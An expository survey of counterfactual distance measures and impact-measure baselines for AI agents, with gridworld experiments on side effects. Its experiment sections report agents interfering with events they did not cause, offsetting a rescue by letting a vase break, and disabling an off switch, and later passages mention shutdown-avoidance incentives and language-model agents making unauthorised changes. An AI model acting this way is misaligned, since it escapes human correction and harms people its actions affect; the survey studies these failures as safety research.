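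Suppose a van driver waits, drives, unloads, returns and parks. If he had not waited, he would have driven, unloaded, returned and parked. The Levenshtein distance between these two histories is 1, because deleting the wait turns the first into the second. The extended Hamming distance is 5, because every remaining activity comes a step earlier and the day is a step shorter.

The choice among these distances can change what counts as a cause. In the motorway example, every route that continues past exit B is equally close under the prefix distance, whatever the driver does next. If any such route turns south through the town to the jam, exit B is no longer a cause. Parreaux and colleagues suggest the prefix distance when nothing else is known about the system, the Hamming distance when the system passes through fixed stages, and the Levenshtein distance when the labels are actions. They leave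 it to future experiments to find out which distance gives sensible causes in which situations. They also show that the Hamming version captures the "but-for" causes of causal models with two-valued variables.

For all three distances, a computer can check a proposed cause in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the model and the path. For the Hamming distance with paths of equal length, the algorithm gives each state a weight of 1 if its label differs from the actual path's label at that step and 0 otherwise. It deletes the states in $C$, then finds the path with the lowest total weight that reaches $E$ and the one with the lowest total weight that avoids $E$. If the path that avoids $E$ has a strictly lower weight, $C$ is a cause. The Levenshtein check also searches for a path with the lowest total weight, but in a larger system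 whose moves include the edits. The prefix check follows the actual labels to the last point where $C$ can still be avoided, then tests whether every continuation that reaches $E$ passes through $C$.

These results assume that the model, the finite path and the candidate cause are given. Parreaux and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a small cause. The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of variables in the model, so even an algorithm that scales well with the number of states can become slow as the number of variables grows.

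### An alarm that stays on

A made-up example shows how a reasonable distance can pick the wrong history for judging whether an agent's action caused an alarm. A system runs for ten steps. The agent acts at step 3, which sets off an alarm that stays on from step 4 to step 10. Only two possible histories lack the action. In the quiet history, there is no alarm. In the fault history, a fault with a probability of 0.001 sets off the alarm at the same moment as the action did.

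Parreaux and colleagues assume that a path ends once it reaches an effect state, because nothing afterwards matters for the effects they study. This alarm stays on once it sounds, so we adapt their definition slightly. We fix the length of every history at ten steps and count only final states with the alarm on as effect states. A history therefore ends in an effect state if the alarm has sounded at any point. Earlier steps with the alarm on are ordinary states and count towards the distance.

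The quiet history differs from the actual one at step 3, where the action is missing, and at steps 4 to 10, where the alarm is missing, so its Hamming distance is 8. The fault history differs only at step 3, so its distance is 1. The fault history is therefore closest, and because the alarm sounds in it too, the action seems to have changed nothing. Ending each history at the first alarm wouldn't change this result. The actual and fault histories would both stop at step 4, but the quiet history would continue to step 10, and its extended Hamming distance would still be 8.

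The fault plays the same role as Moe's banana peel and the broken wire in the Nixon objection. Lewis answered the wire objection by appealing to the traces that events leave behind. A small model records hardly any traces, so the labels in the fault history match the actual ones exactly from step 4 onward. Lewis's rules, applied literally to these labels, would also favour the fault history because they rank exact match above avoiding a small breach of law. If the labels included a log entry recording what set off the alarm, steps 4 to 10 of the fault history would also differ from the actual history. The two histories would then tie at 8, and the action would still not be a cause.

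The prefix distance also gives a tie. Both alternatives agree with the actual history for the first two steps and differ from it at step 3, so both are at distance $2^{-2}$. One of them contains the alarm, so condition 2 fails.

We can try giving the fault more weight. Parreaux and colleagues note that a Hamming distance can weight some mismatches more heavily than others. A common weight for an event of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, which is about 10 for a probability of 0.001. The fault history is now at a distance of about 11 and the quiet history is still at 8, so the quiet history is closest and the action caused the alarm.

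But this result depends on how long the alarm lasts:

| Steps with the alarm on | Cost of the quiet history | Cost of the fault history | Is the action a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | about 11 | yes |
| 9 | 10 | about 11 | yes |
| 10 | 11 | just under 11 | no |
| 100 | 101 | about 11 | no |

If the histories run longer and the alarm lasts ten steps or more, the fault history again ranks as closest. This is backwards, because a longer alarm is a larger effect and should not clear the agent of causing it. Recording the original system twice as often causes the same reversal, because the alarm then lasts fourteen steps. The size of the penalty is also arbitrary. With natural logarithms, the penalty for the fault would be 6.9 instead of 10, and the fault history would rank as closest even with the original seven steps. Any fixed penalty fails for long enough effects, because their length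 will exceed it.

Ranking the criteria in strict priority avoids the reversal. The length of the shared past comes first, then the improbability of the faults, then the number of later mismatches, and each criterion is used only if the ones before it tie. The quiet history scores $(2^{-2}, 0, 8)$ and the fault history $(2^{-2}, 10, 1)$. They tie on shared past, and the quiet history ranks as closer on faults. The comparison stops there, before it reaches the alarm, so the result would be the same if the quiet history's final entry were 8,000 instead of 8.

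In general, faults should come after the shared past, although either order works in this example. Otherwise the ordering could rank a history that departs at step 1, where an ordinary change of circumstances gives the agent no reason to act, above one in which the agent fails to act at step 3. That would allow the backtracking that Lewis tried to exclude.

Strict priority also discards information that an evaluator may need, because it keeps only the most likely continuation. If the fault had a probability of 0.4, the quiet history would still come first, and the baseline would contain no alarm even though the alarm would have sounded anyway four times in ten.

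### Histories that share a past

An ordering that compares the shared past first treats histories as branches of a tree. Logicians originally developed this picture to describe an open future, and *Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (Khaitovich, 2021) combines it with similarity orderings. The tree consists of moments, and a history is a complete path through it. The moments before any given moment form a single line, so each moment has only one past, though it may have many futures. Alternative histories therefore agree up to some moment and then divide.

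In such a tree, a history can branch off from the actual one without a miracle, because more than one continuation was possible. Khaitovich notes that Lewis's picture of small miracles has nearly the same shape, with a shared past and a fork. A determinist can therefore use the tree too, by reading each fork as the place where a miracle would have occurred.

In the tree, we also have to specify the moment from which we are judging. Khaitovich imagines a tournament in which Aristotle beats Berkeley and goes on to debate Chrysippus. A fan says that if Chrysippus were debating Berkeley, he would win. If we consider only histories that pass through the present moment, no such debate is possible, because Aristotle has already won. The fan's claim is then vacuously true, and so is the claim that Chrysippus would lose. To say something informative, the fan has to go back to before the first match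 and suppose that Berkeley had won it. A weaker restriction allows any history but compares moments at the same time, and under it the fan's original sentence makes sense.

Khaitovich requires neither restriction, because ordinary speech is too varied. "If I were 17, I wouldn't be able to buy wine" is usually about the speaker's actual past, not a present in which he has aged more slowly. Some restriction on times is still useful for measuring impact. At ten o'clock, every history that passes through the present contains the scheduling assistant's decision to move the van, so we have to go back to before the decision to find an alternative. We then compare the alternative with the actual history, both at ten o'clock.

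But the tree shows only where histories divide. The quiet history and the fault history branch from the actual one at the same moment, and nothing in the tree makes either of them closer to the actual history, so we still need an ordering of the branches.

### Histories that cannot be compared

A distance gives every history a number, so any two can be compared. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, consider this unrealistic. They compare alternatives by the changes each makes to the actual history. One alternative is at least as close as another if the other includes all of its changes. If each makes a change that the other doesn't, the two can't be ranked, even as equally close.

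To see how incomparability differs from a tie, suppose an agent sends emails at steps 2 and 5, and we ask what would have happened if it had sent only one. Omitting the email at step 5 changes only that step, but omitting the one at step 2 also removes a reply at step 7. By Hamming distance, the history without the later email is closer, because it differs from the actual history at one step instead of two. Under the subset rule, neither $\{5\}$ nor $\{2, 7\}$ contains the other, so the two histories are incomparable and both are among the closest.

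Lewis's official test can give the wrong answer when histories are incomparable. It counts a counterfactual as true if the consequent holds in some history that satisfies the antecedent and in every closer history that does so. Finkbeiner and Siber show the problem with an elevator that keeps moving between the bottom and middle floors of a three-storey building. Consider the claim that if it had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have been at the top two steps after the start. It could have made the double move at once or on a later trip, and these alternatives are incomparable. The claim should be false because the elevator might have made the double move later, but the test makes it true because the history with the immediate double move meets the condition. The test also makes it false that if the elevator had moved up twice in a row, it might have been at the top two steps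 after the start, although an immediate double move is one of the closest possibilities.

They repair both operators. Their "Universal Would" requires that, from every history in which the antecedent $A$ holds, we can move to one at least as close in which $A$ holds and beyond which the outcome $B$ never fails:

$$\forall h_1 \in A \;\; \exists h_2 \in A,\, h_2 \leq h_1 \;\; \forall h_3 \leq h_2: \; h_3 \in A \Rightarrow h_3 \in B.$$

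Here $h_2 \leq h_1$ means that $h_2$ is at least as close to the actual history as $h_1$. (The claim is also true if no history satisfies $A$.) The "Existential Might" operator requires only that $B$ remain possible along some line of ever closer histories. Both operators agree with Lewis's when every pair of histories is comparable. For a baseline, "would" now means that all the incomparable closest histories agree. If they disagree, the baseline is a set of histories, as with ties.

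The formula also works when there is no closest history, which happens easily in systems that run forever. Suppose the elevator had eventually moved only downwards. A history in which it starts doing so after 100 trips is closer to the actual one than a history in which it starts after 99. Starting later always gives a closer history, so none is the closest.

*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to find causes automatically, and measures distance only over inputs, not over outputs such as an alarm. In one of its examples, either of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, can produce an output, and in the actual history $x$ does. Removing $x$ and adding $y$ changes the actual history more than removing $x$ alone. The closest history without $x$ therefore has neither input, so the output doesn't occur and $x$ counts as a cause.

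This also solves the alarm problem. If the action and the fault are both inputs, the quiet history changes only the action, while the fault history changes both, so the quiet history is closer no matter how long the alarm lasts. If the fault is instead a chance event inside the system, the two histories are equally close. The action still counts as a cause because Finkbeiner and colleagues, unlike Parreaux and colleagues, require only that some outcome of the changed inputs avoid the effect, as long as the actual inputs would always have produced it.

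The modeller has to decide what counts as an input, and that decision can determine the answer. In the van example, suppose the assistant had been offline. If the dispatcher's decisions are inputs, the closest history keeps them as they were, so she does nothing and the van arrives at 9:00. If her decisions are outputs that depend on what she sees, she notices the urgent order and the van arrives at 9:45. So the modeller needs causal knowledge before choosing the inputs, as with Kment's amendment.

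On this approach, a cause is the largest set of input sequences that meets two conditions. Every sequence in the set guarantees the effect, and if the set contains a sequence, it also contains every sequence closer to the actual one. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, prove that the automaton describing this set can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the effect's description and exponentially with the size of the system. They also show when a cause has the same form as its effect. If the effect is that something happens at some point, such as an alarm coming on, a finite stretch of history can establish the cause too, which is useful to an investigator with a finite log. There is no such guarantee if the effect is that the alarm eventually stays on forever.

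### Distances between strategies

The orderings so far compare single histories, but we may want to know what was wrong with an agent's policy, which also determines what the agent would do in situations that never arose. Parreaux and colleagues study this in two-player games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. They consider strategies in which each choice depends only on the current state. A set of states $C$ is a cause of a strategy's failure if the strategy can lose by passing through $C$, some strategy avoids $C$, and all the strategies closest to the original that avoid $C$ win.

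Several distances between strategies have been proposed. One extends the prefix distance by measuring how long two strategies allow exactly the same openings. Another counts the states in which two strategies choose differently, including states that play never reaches. The last counts the states where the strategies differ along each possible course of play and takes the largest count. In one small game, the choice of distance changes both which strategy is closest and what the smallest cause of the player's defeat is.

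A computer can check causes in polynomial time with the prefix version, and also with the simple count if the game has no loops. But with the distance based on courses of play, even deciding whether two strategies are at least a certain distance apart is NP-complete, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

A cause identifies the states the player should avoid, but not the decisions to change. Parreaux and colleagues define an explanation as a set of states such that changing the decision in exactly those states can produce a winning strategy. Given a cause, a computer can find an explanation in polynomial time. It is harder to check whether the explanation is minimal, meaning that it disturbs the original strategy as little as possible. This problem is coNP-complete if we measure disturbance by the number of changed decisions. Finding a smaller explanation proves that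 the first is not minimal, but nobody knows an efficient general way to confirm that no smaller one exists.

The proof relies on a known hard problem, removing the fewest points from a network so that no loops remain. A player trying to reach a target loses if her opponent can keep the game in a loop, so she has to change at least one decision in every such loop. For the distance based on courses of play, no polynomial-time algorithm can check minimality either unless P equals NP, though the problem becomes tractable when the original strategy leaves no loops in the game.

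Even where the computation is feasible, the closest strategy is rarely one that does nothing. If the scheduling assistant's only mistake is how it handles urgent orders, the closest strategy that avoids the mistake changes those decisions and still plans every other route. A similarity ordering over policies would therefore compare the assistant with a slightly better one, whereas most impact measures compare it with one that is switched off.

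## Which baselines do AI impact measures use, and what does each keep fixed?

The penalty formula in an impact measure compares the actual state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$. An older choice of baseline is the state when the agent started, which requires no counterfactual. Other measures use the state that would have resulted if the agent had been idle, either for its whole run or for a single step.

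### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state in which someone deployed the agent:

$$s'_t = s_0.$$

It comes from research on safe exploration, in which an agent learns to return to its starting point after each attempt.

The inaction baseline is the state that would hold at time $t$ if the agent had taken a no-op at every step since the start:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(0)}.$$

The number in brackets is the last moment at which the imagined history still matches the actual one. From then on, the agent does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline moves that moment forward to one step ago:

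$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}.$$

In the van example, suppose the assistant started work at six and it is now ten. The starting-state baseline is the firm as it was at six, with every van in the depot. The inaction baseline is the firm as it would be at ten if the assistant had done nothing since six. The stepwise baseline is the firm as it would be if the assistant had withheld its latest instruction, with the effects of its earlier instructions still in place.

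Lindner and colleagues point out that Armstrong and Levinstein compare the agent with a world in which nobody deployed it, while later work compares it with a deployed agent that always takes the no-op. These baselines can differ because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being present, as when the dispatcher leaves an urgent order to an assistant that is doing nothing.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use a baseline to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. The baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor effective. They take the default policy as given and leave how to choose it to later work.

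### The baselines as similarity orderings

A similarity ordering is one possible way to specify what each baseline keeps fixed. This reading of the baselines is a reconstruction, but one simple ranking reproduces two of the three.

Under the prefix distance, a history is closer to the actual one the longer the past they share. If the antecedent is that the agent did nothing instead of its last action, the closest histories match the actual one up to $s_{t-1}$ and then contain a no-op, which gives the stepwise baseline. If the antecedent is that the agent never acted, no history that satisfies it can match the actual one beyond the agent's first real action. The closest histories then start from $s_0$ and contain only no-ops, which gives the inaction baseline.

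The ranking is the same in both cases, and only the antecedent differs, as with Lewis's rules in the van example.

The antecedent has to specify the no-op. If we suppose only that the assistant did not send its last instruction, it might have sent nothing, or sent the van to the coast instead. Both histories have the same past as the actual one, so they rank as equally similar to it.

The starting state doesn't fit this scheme because it is a past moment, not an alternative history. To make it a history, we would have to imagine a world that froze at six o'clock, with no traffic and no dispatcher at work, and no sensible ordering would rank that world as close. However, if the agent is the only thing that ever changes its environment, the starting state and the inaction baseline are identical, because doing nothing leaves everything as it was at the start.

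A shared past settles what happens next only in a deterministic environment. If the dispatcher chooses between the bridge and the tunnel by chance, both outcomes branch off at the same moment and are equally close. Lindner and colleagues accordingly write the two inaction baselines as probability distributions over states,

$$T(s_t \mid s_0, \pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{and} \quad T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi_{\text{inaction}}),$$

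where $\pi_{\text{inaction}}$ is the policy of always taking the no-op. A designer can average over the distribution or hold chance events fixed with a random seed, but the length of the shared past gives no reason to prefer either.

| Baseline | Antecedent | What stays fixed | What counts as the agent's impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | none | the whole state, as it was at the start | every change since the start, whoever caused it |
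| Inaction | the agent did nothing since the start | the starting state | the results of all the agent's actions, including the completed task |
| Stepwise inaction | the agent did nothing instead of its last action | everything up to the previous step, including the agent's earlier work | the results of the last action |

### Measuring lost abilities

Once a designer has a baseline state, the simplest deviation measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get there from the actual state. Krakovna and colleagues, in their earlier paper on relative reachability, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

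$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The unreachability measure is then

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a baseline ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, so the deviation is about 0.10. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the baseline, so the deviation includes only changes that the agent may be unable to reverse.

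Unreachability is at its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty is therefore the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, and it gives an agent that has to break one no reason to avoid breaking the others.

Relative reachability is meant to fix this. For each state $s$ of the environment, it works out how much harder $s$ is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline:

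$$L(s) = \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\big).$$

The deviation is the average of these losses over all $n$ states:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s} L(s).$$

Krakovna and colleagues consider two vases, each either whole or broken, which gives four states. Without discounting, an agent that leaves both vases whole can still reach all four states. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the deviation is $1/2$. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the deviation is $3/4$. The unreachability measure would give 1 in both cases.

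If their sum is extended to more vases, the deviation after $k$ breakages is $1 - 2^{-k}$. This is 0.999 for ten broken vases and only very slightly more for a hundred, so even with the fix, the measure is sensitive mainly to the first few breakages. This happens because every combination of whole and broken vases counts equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would bring back some of the human input that impact measures were supposed to save.

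Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed the third measure, attainable utility, in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They replace the list of states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, each standing for a goal the agent might have had. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues,

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|,$$

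where $V_r(s)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ could collect under $r$. If each reward function gives 1 point for reaching one particular state and nothing otherwise, attainable utility is close to relative reachability. One difference remains, because the vertical bars make gains count as well as losses. Either measure can be set up either way, and the choice affects some of the experimental results.

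Both measures compare what the agent could still do, not which facts have changed. If an agent rearranges the furniture but can put everything back, undiscounted relative reachability is zero, even though many facts have changed. Breaking a vase changes only one fact, but the agent can no longer reach any future with an intact vase. Designers like this approach because they don't have to list the facts that matter. *Conservative Agency* argues that preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves the ability to pursue the correct goal, which the designer failed to specify. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated reward functions, which contain no information about the correct goal, led to conservative and effective behaviour.

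Relative reachability also compares options one by one, whereas a measure of total options, such as empowerment (roughly, how much control an agent has over its future), can miss the loss of one option when another replaces it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that replaces sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks, may end up with as many options as before.

But these abilities belong to the agent. If the assistant delivers the shop's order an hour late, it can still send any van anywhere tomorrow. Its abilities have barely changed, so neither measure records much of the shopkeeper's wasted hour. A designer who cares about that hour would have to include a reward function for punctual deliveries, which again requires someone to list what matters.

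### Sushi, vase and box

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of the three baselines with the three measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state and corrects it by trial and error. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes, acting at random less and less often, and had a perfect model of what a no-op would lead to. They scored its behaviour 1 if it was what the designers wanted and 0 if it was not, and the agent could not observe this score. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

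For each penalty, the researchers tried eight scales from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes the failures more informative than the successes. A penalty that failed did not work at any of the eight scales, but a designer outside a gridworld has no hidden score to help find a scale that works.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't change how fast it can get there. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized for lost reachability or attainable utility removed the dish and scored 0. They did this because no state containing sushi can be reached once the person has eaten it, and the starting-state baseline counts that loss against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this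 interference, meaning that the agent prevents a change that it did not cause and that nobody asked it to stop.

The two inaction baselines avoided interference. The person eats the sushi in those baselines too, so the agent has no loss to prevent. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also avoided interference, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behavior.

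In the Vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. Scaling down the penalty would not help, because the agent has already collected its points and loses none by moving, so it still gains by ending any positive penalty.

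Some penalties did not lead to offsetting. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible and does not reduce the agent's abilities, so undiscounted measures that count only losses do not penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset. The stepwise baseline prevented offsetting under every measure. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the past that the actual history and the baseline share, so it appears in both.

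In the Box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The unreachability measure is therefore at its maximum on both paths, and agents using it took the shorter one under every baseline. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer path, because a box in a corner rules out more future states.

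| Undesired behaviour | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the sushi | unreachability | no | no | no |
| | relative reachability, attainable utility | yes | no | no |
| Puts the vase back | unreachability, discounted | no | yes | no |
| | unreachability, undiscounted | no | no | no |
| | relative reachability, discounted | no | yes | no |
| | relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | no | no | no |
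| | relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | no | yes | no |
| | attainable utility, losses only | no | in some runs | no |
| | attainable utility, gains and losses | no | yes | no |
| Pushes the box into the corner | unreachability | yes | yes | yes |
| | relative reachability, attainable utility | no | no | no |

The stepwise baseline passed all three tests with either relative reachability or attainable utility. Undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline also passed all three, as long as it counted only losses. These environments test for faults the researchers already had in mind, and Krakovna and colleagues say there may be other bad incentives they had not considered.

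A fourth environment shows a drawback of counting only losses. The agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when their measures of reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when the measures also counted gains. This is probably because the switch has already ended the episode in the baseline, so an agent that stays on has gained abilities, which a losses-only measure does not penalize. But a measure that penalizes gains also penalizes improvements that the agent's designers would welcome. Krakovna and colleagues have no stepwise results of their own for this environment, because their way of handling delayed effects assumes a deterministic environment and this one is not deterministic. They refer readers to Turner and his co-authors, who tested the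 stepwise baseline there with a different method.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Taken literally, the stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes longer than one step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still whole one step later in both the actual state and the baseline. By the time it hits the ground, the drop is part of their shared past, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized.

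The usual repair is to compare projected futures. An inaction rollout starts from a given state and predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state and compares the two. Turner and his co-authors compare them at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later moments. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ for some goal $x$, its rollout value is

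$$RV_x(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big),$$

and the penalty depends on the difference between the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline state.

Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Let the value be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards. The rollout from the baseline, where the vase never breaks, has a value of 1, and the rollout from the actual state has a value of $1 - \gamma^2$. The difference is $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98 if $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent receives nearly the full penalty before the vase breaks. If the vase took a hundred steps to reach the end of the belt, the difference would be about 0.37. The penalty is therefore smaller for slower damage, by an amount that depends on the discount factor the designer chooses.

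The designer compares two projected histories, neither of which is the actual one. In the first, the agent stops after its latest action, and in the second, it stops just before that action. Lindner and colleagues object that many actions make sense only as part of a series. An agent that jumps would normally prepare to land, but in the rollout it does nothing in mid-air and crashes. If the assistant tells a driver to leave his route and then tells him where to go, the rollout for the first message leaves him parked at the roadside indefinitely. Lindner and colleagues suggest projecting the agent's own policy forward instead. That would be more realistic, but the designer would then need to predict everything the agent will do, and the penalty would depend on a policy that is still changing in response to the penalty.

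### The open door

Rollouts also leave a harder problem, which the 2020 paper illustrates with an agent that must open the front door to leave for the store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. It should therefore close the door behind it, which is a kind of offsetting because it undoes the result of an earlier action.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a broken vase and zero for all other effects. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in the rollout from the open door but not in the rollout from the closed door, so the agent receives a 1-point penalty. Once it is outside, the baseline starts with the door already open. If the agent walks away, the vase breaks in both rollouts and there is no further penalty. If it closes the door, the first penalty still stands,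 and a measure that counts gains as well as losses adds a second point for saving the vase. Closing the door therefore never lowers the total penalty, and it makes the trip longer.

The inaction baseline gives the right incentive. If the agent had never acted, the door would have stayed closed and the vase would be whole. The agent therefore deviates from the baseline if it leaves the door open and the vase breaks, and it can avoid this deviation by closing the door.

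As a similarity ordering, the stepwise baseline requires the alternative history to share the actual past up to the current step. That past keeps growing and soon includes the agent's own mistakes, so the counterfactual question changes at every step. Each answer can be correct. For example, once the door is open, it is true that the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step. But adding up the answers doesn't give the impact of the whole trip, which is zero if the agent closes the door.

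So we want agents to offset opening the door by closing it, but not to offset saving the vase by putting it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects that are merely instrumental to the task, such as an open door on the way to the store, from effects that are the reason for doing it, such as a vase that stays whole. Neither inaction baseline separates these two kinds of effect, because the stepwise baseline gives no reason to offset anything and the inaction baseline rewards offsetting everything.

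### Rewarding future tasks

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason that side effects matter: we may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore add a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each future task $i$ is to reach some goal state, all goal states are equally likely, and the value of the task from state $s$ is

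$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big],$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes to get there.

On its own, this reward leads to interference. If the person eats the sushi, no future task can involve that sushi, so the agent does better by taking it away. The paper gives a minimal case with two states, in which the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ by default and can't go back. The agent gains by blocking the change whenever

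$$F(0) > (1 - \gamma)\, F(1),$$

where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the future task is to reach $x_0$ or $x_1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves the world alone only if the second task is at least a hundred times as likely as the first.

This calculation relies on a formal definition of interference, which the earlier work lacked. Under this definition, the reward for the current task is set to zero, so the agent has no legitimate reason to depart from the default policy. If any policy still earns more than the default, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

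To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the default policy from the start of the episode. For each future task, the real agent earns its reward only once both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, the value of the task becomes

$$V_i^*(s_t, s'_t) = \min\big(V_i^*(s_t),\, V_i^*(s'_t)\big).$$

The agent can't gain by saving the sushi, because the reference agent has no sushi and never finishes the task. The central step of the proof is that an agent following the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns the full $V_i^*(s'_t)$, which the minimum can never exceed. This step fails if the environment involves chance, because two agents with the same policy can end up in different states. Krakovna and colleagues prove the result only for deterministic environments and leave the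 general case open.

In that deterministic setting, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability, so the main practical change is the baseline. The reference agent starts from $s_0$, which restores the inaction baseline. The paper recommends this baseline over the stepwise one because of the door example.

The experiments compared the future-task reward with no extra reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The environments were the sushi belt, the box, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and puzzles in which the agent collects coins with boxes in the way. The agent with no extra reward caused every avoidable side effect on vases and boxes. The reversibility reward protected only the vase. Collecting a coin in the puzzles is irreversible, so the agent lost that reward whatever it did with the boxes, and it pushed them against the walls.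 Agents with the exact future-task reward caused no side effects in the environments where the researchers could compute it, and they did not interfere with the sushi if the reward included the reference agent.

This time, the researchers chose the largest weight on future tasks that still let the agent complete its current task, which a real designer could do, instead of tuning the weight against a hidden score. The method had trouble with larger problems. In the puzzle with three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. The researchers did not train agents on the door environment, so the case for starting the baseline at $s_0$ rests on the worked example.

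If the inaction baseline is used again, the agent again has a reason to return the vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues report a proposal to prevent this by rewarding every state in which the task remains done. The agent then earns reward at each step while the vase is off the belt, so it has a reason not to put it back. They raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with the finished task. Second, many tasks have no point at which they are finished. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being shut down.

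A compromise is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The antecedent is then that the agent has done nothing since its last reward. This handles both examples. Taking the vase off the belt earns the reward and restarts the baseline, so the agent has nothing to offset. The trip to the store earns nothing until the agent arrives, so an open door still counts against it on the way. But this works only when rewards are rare and mark the actual completion of a task. If the agent earned a point for every step towards the store, its baseline would restart just outside the door, and the open door would again be part of the past that the baseline keeps fixed.

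### Larger agents and language models

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Exact relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical beyond gridworlds. Lindner and colleagues mention work from 2020 that extended attainable utility to more complex environments. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require observable states and advanced agents operate in environments that nobody can fully observe.

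Newer designs still use the old baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for an agent that imagines the results of an action before taking it. The paper rejects the starting-state baseline because it would penalize the agent for changes the agent didn't cause, and the inaction baseline because it could penalize the agent repeatedly for the same action. But as the open door example shows, an agent penalized only once for each action can't remove the penalty by undoing the action.

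*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* comes close to testing the stepwise comparison for language-model agents. Its penalty is based on how differently a panel of overseers scores a proposed action and a cautious default action, but the overseers don't predict what would follow from either one.

Other recent studies of language-model agents measure side effects without an inaction baseline. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) looks at agents that do favours for one team at the expense of an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team cut the harmful share from 43.9% to 24.1%. The penalty also cut the share of favours that the agents granted, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less.

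*Task Success Is Not Enough* replays an agent's changes on the initial state of a simulated office and flags any that the user had not authorised. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorised change, with rates ranging from 5.5% to 25.9% by model. This method works because nobody else changes the simulated inboxes and calendars, so the starting state is the same as the inaction baseline and there are no outside events for the agent to interfere with.

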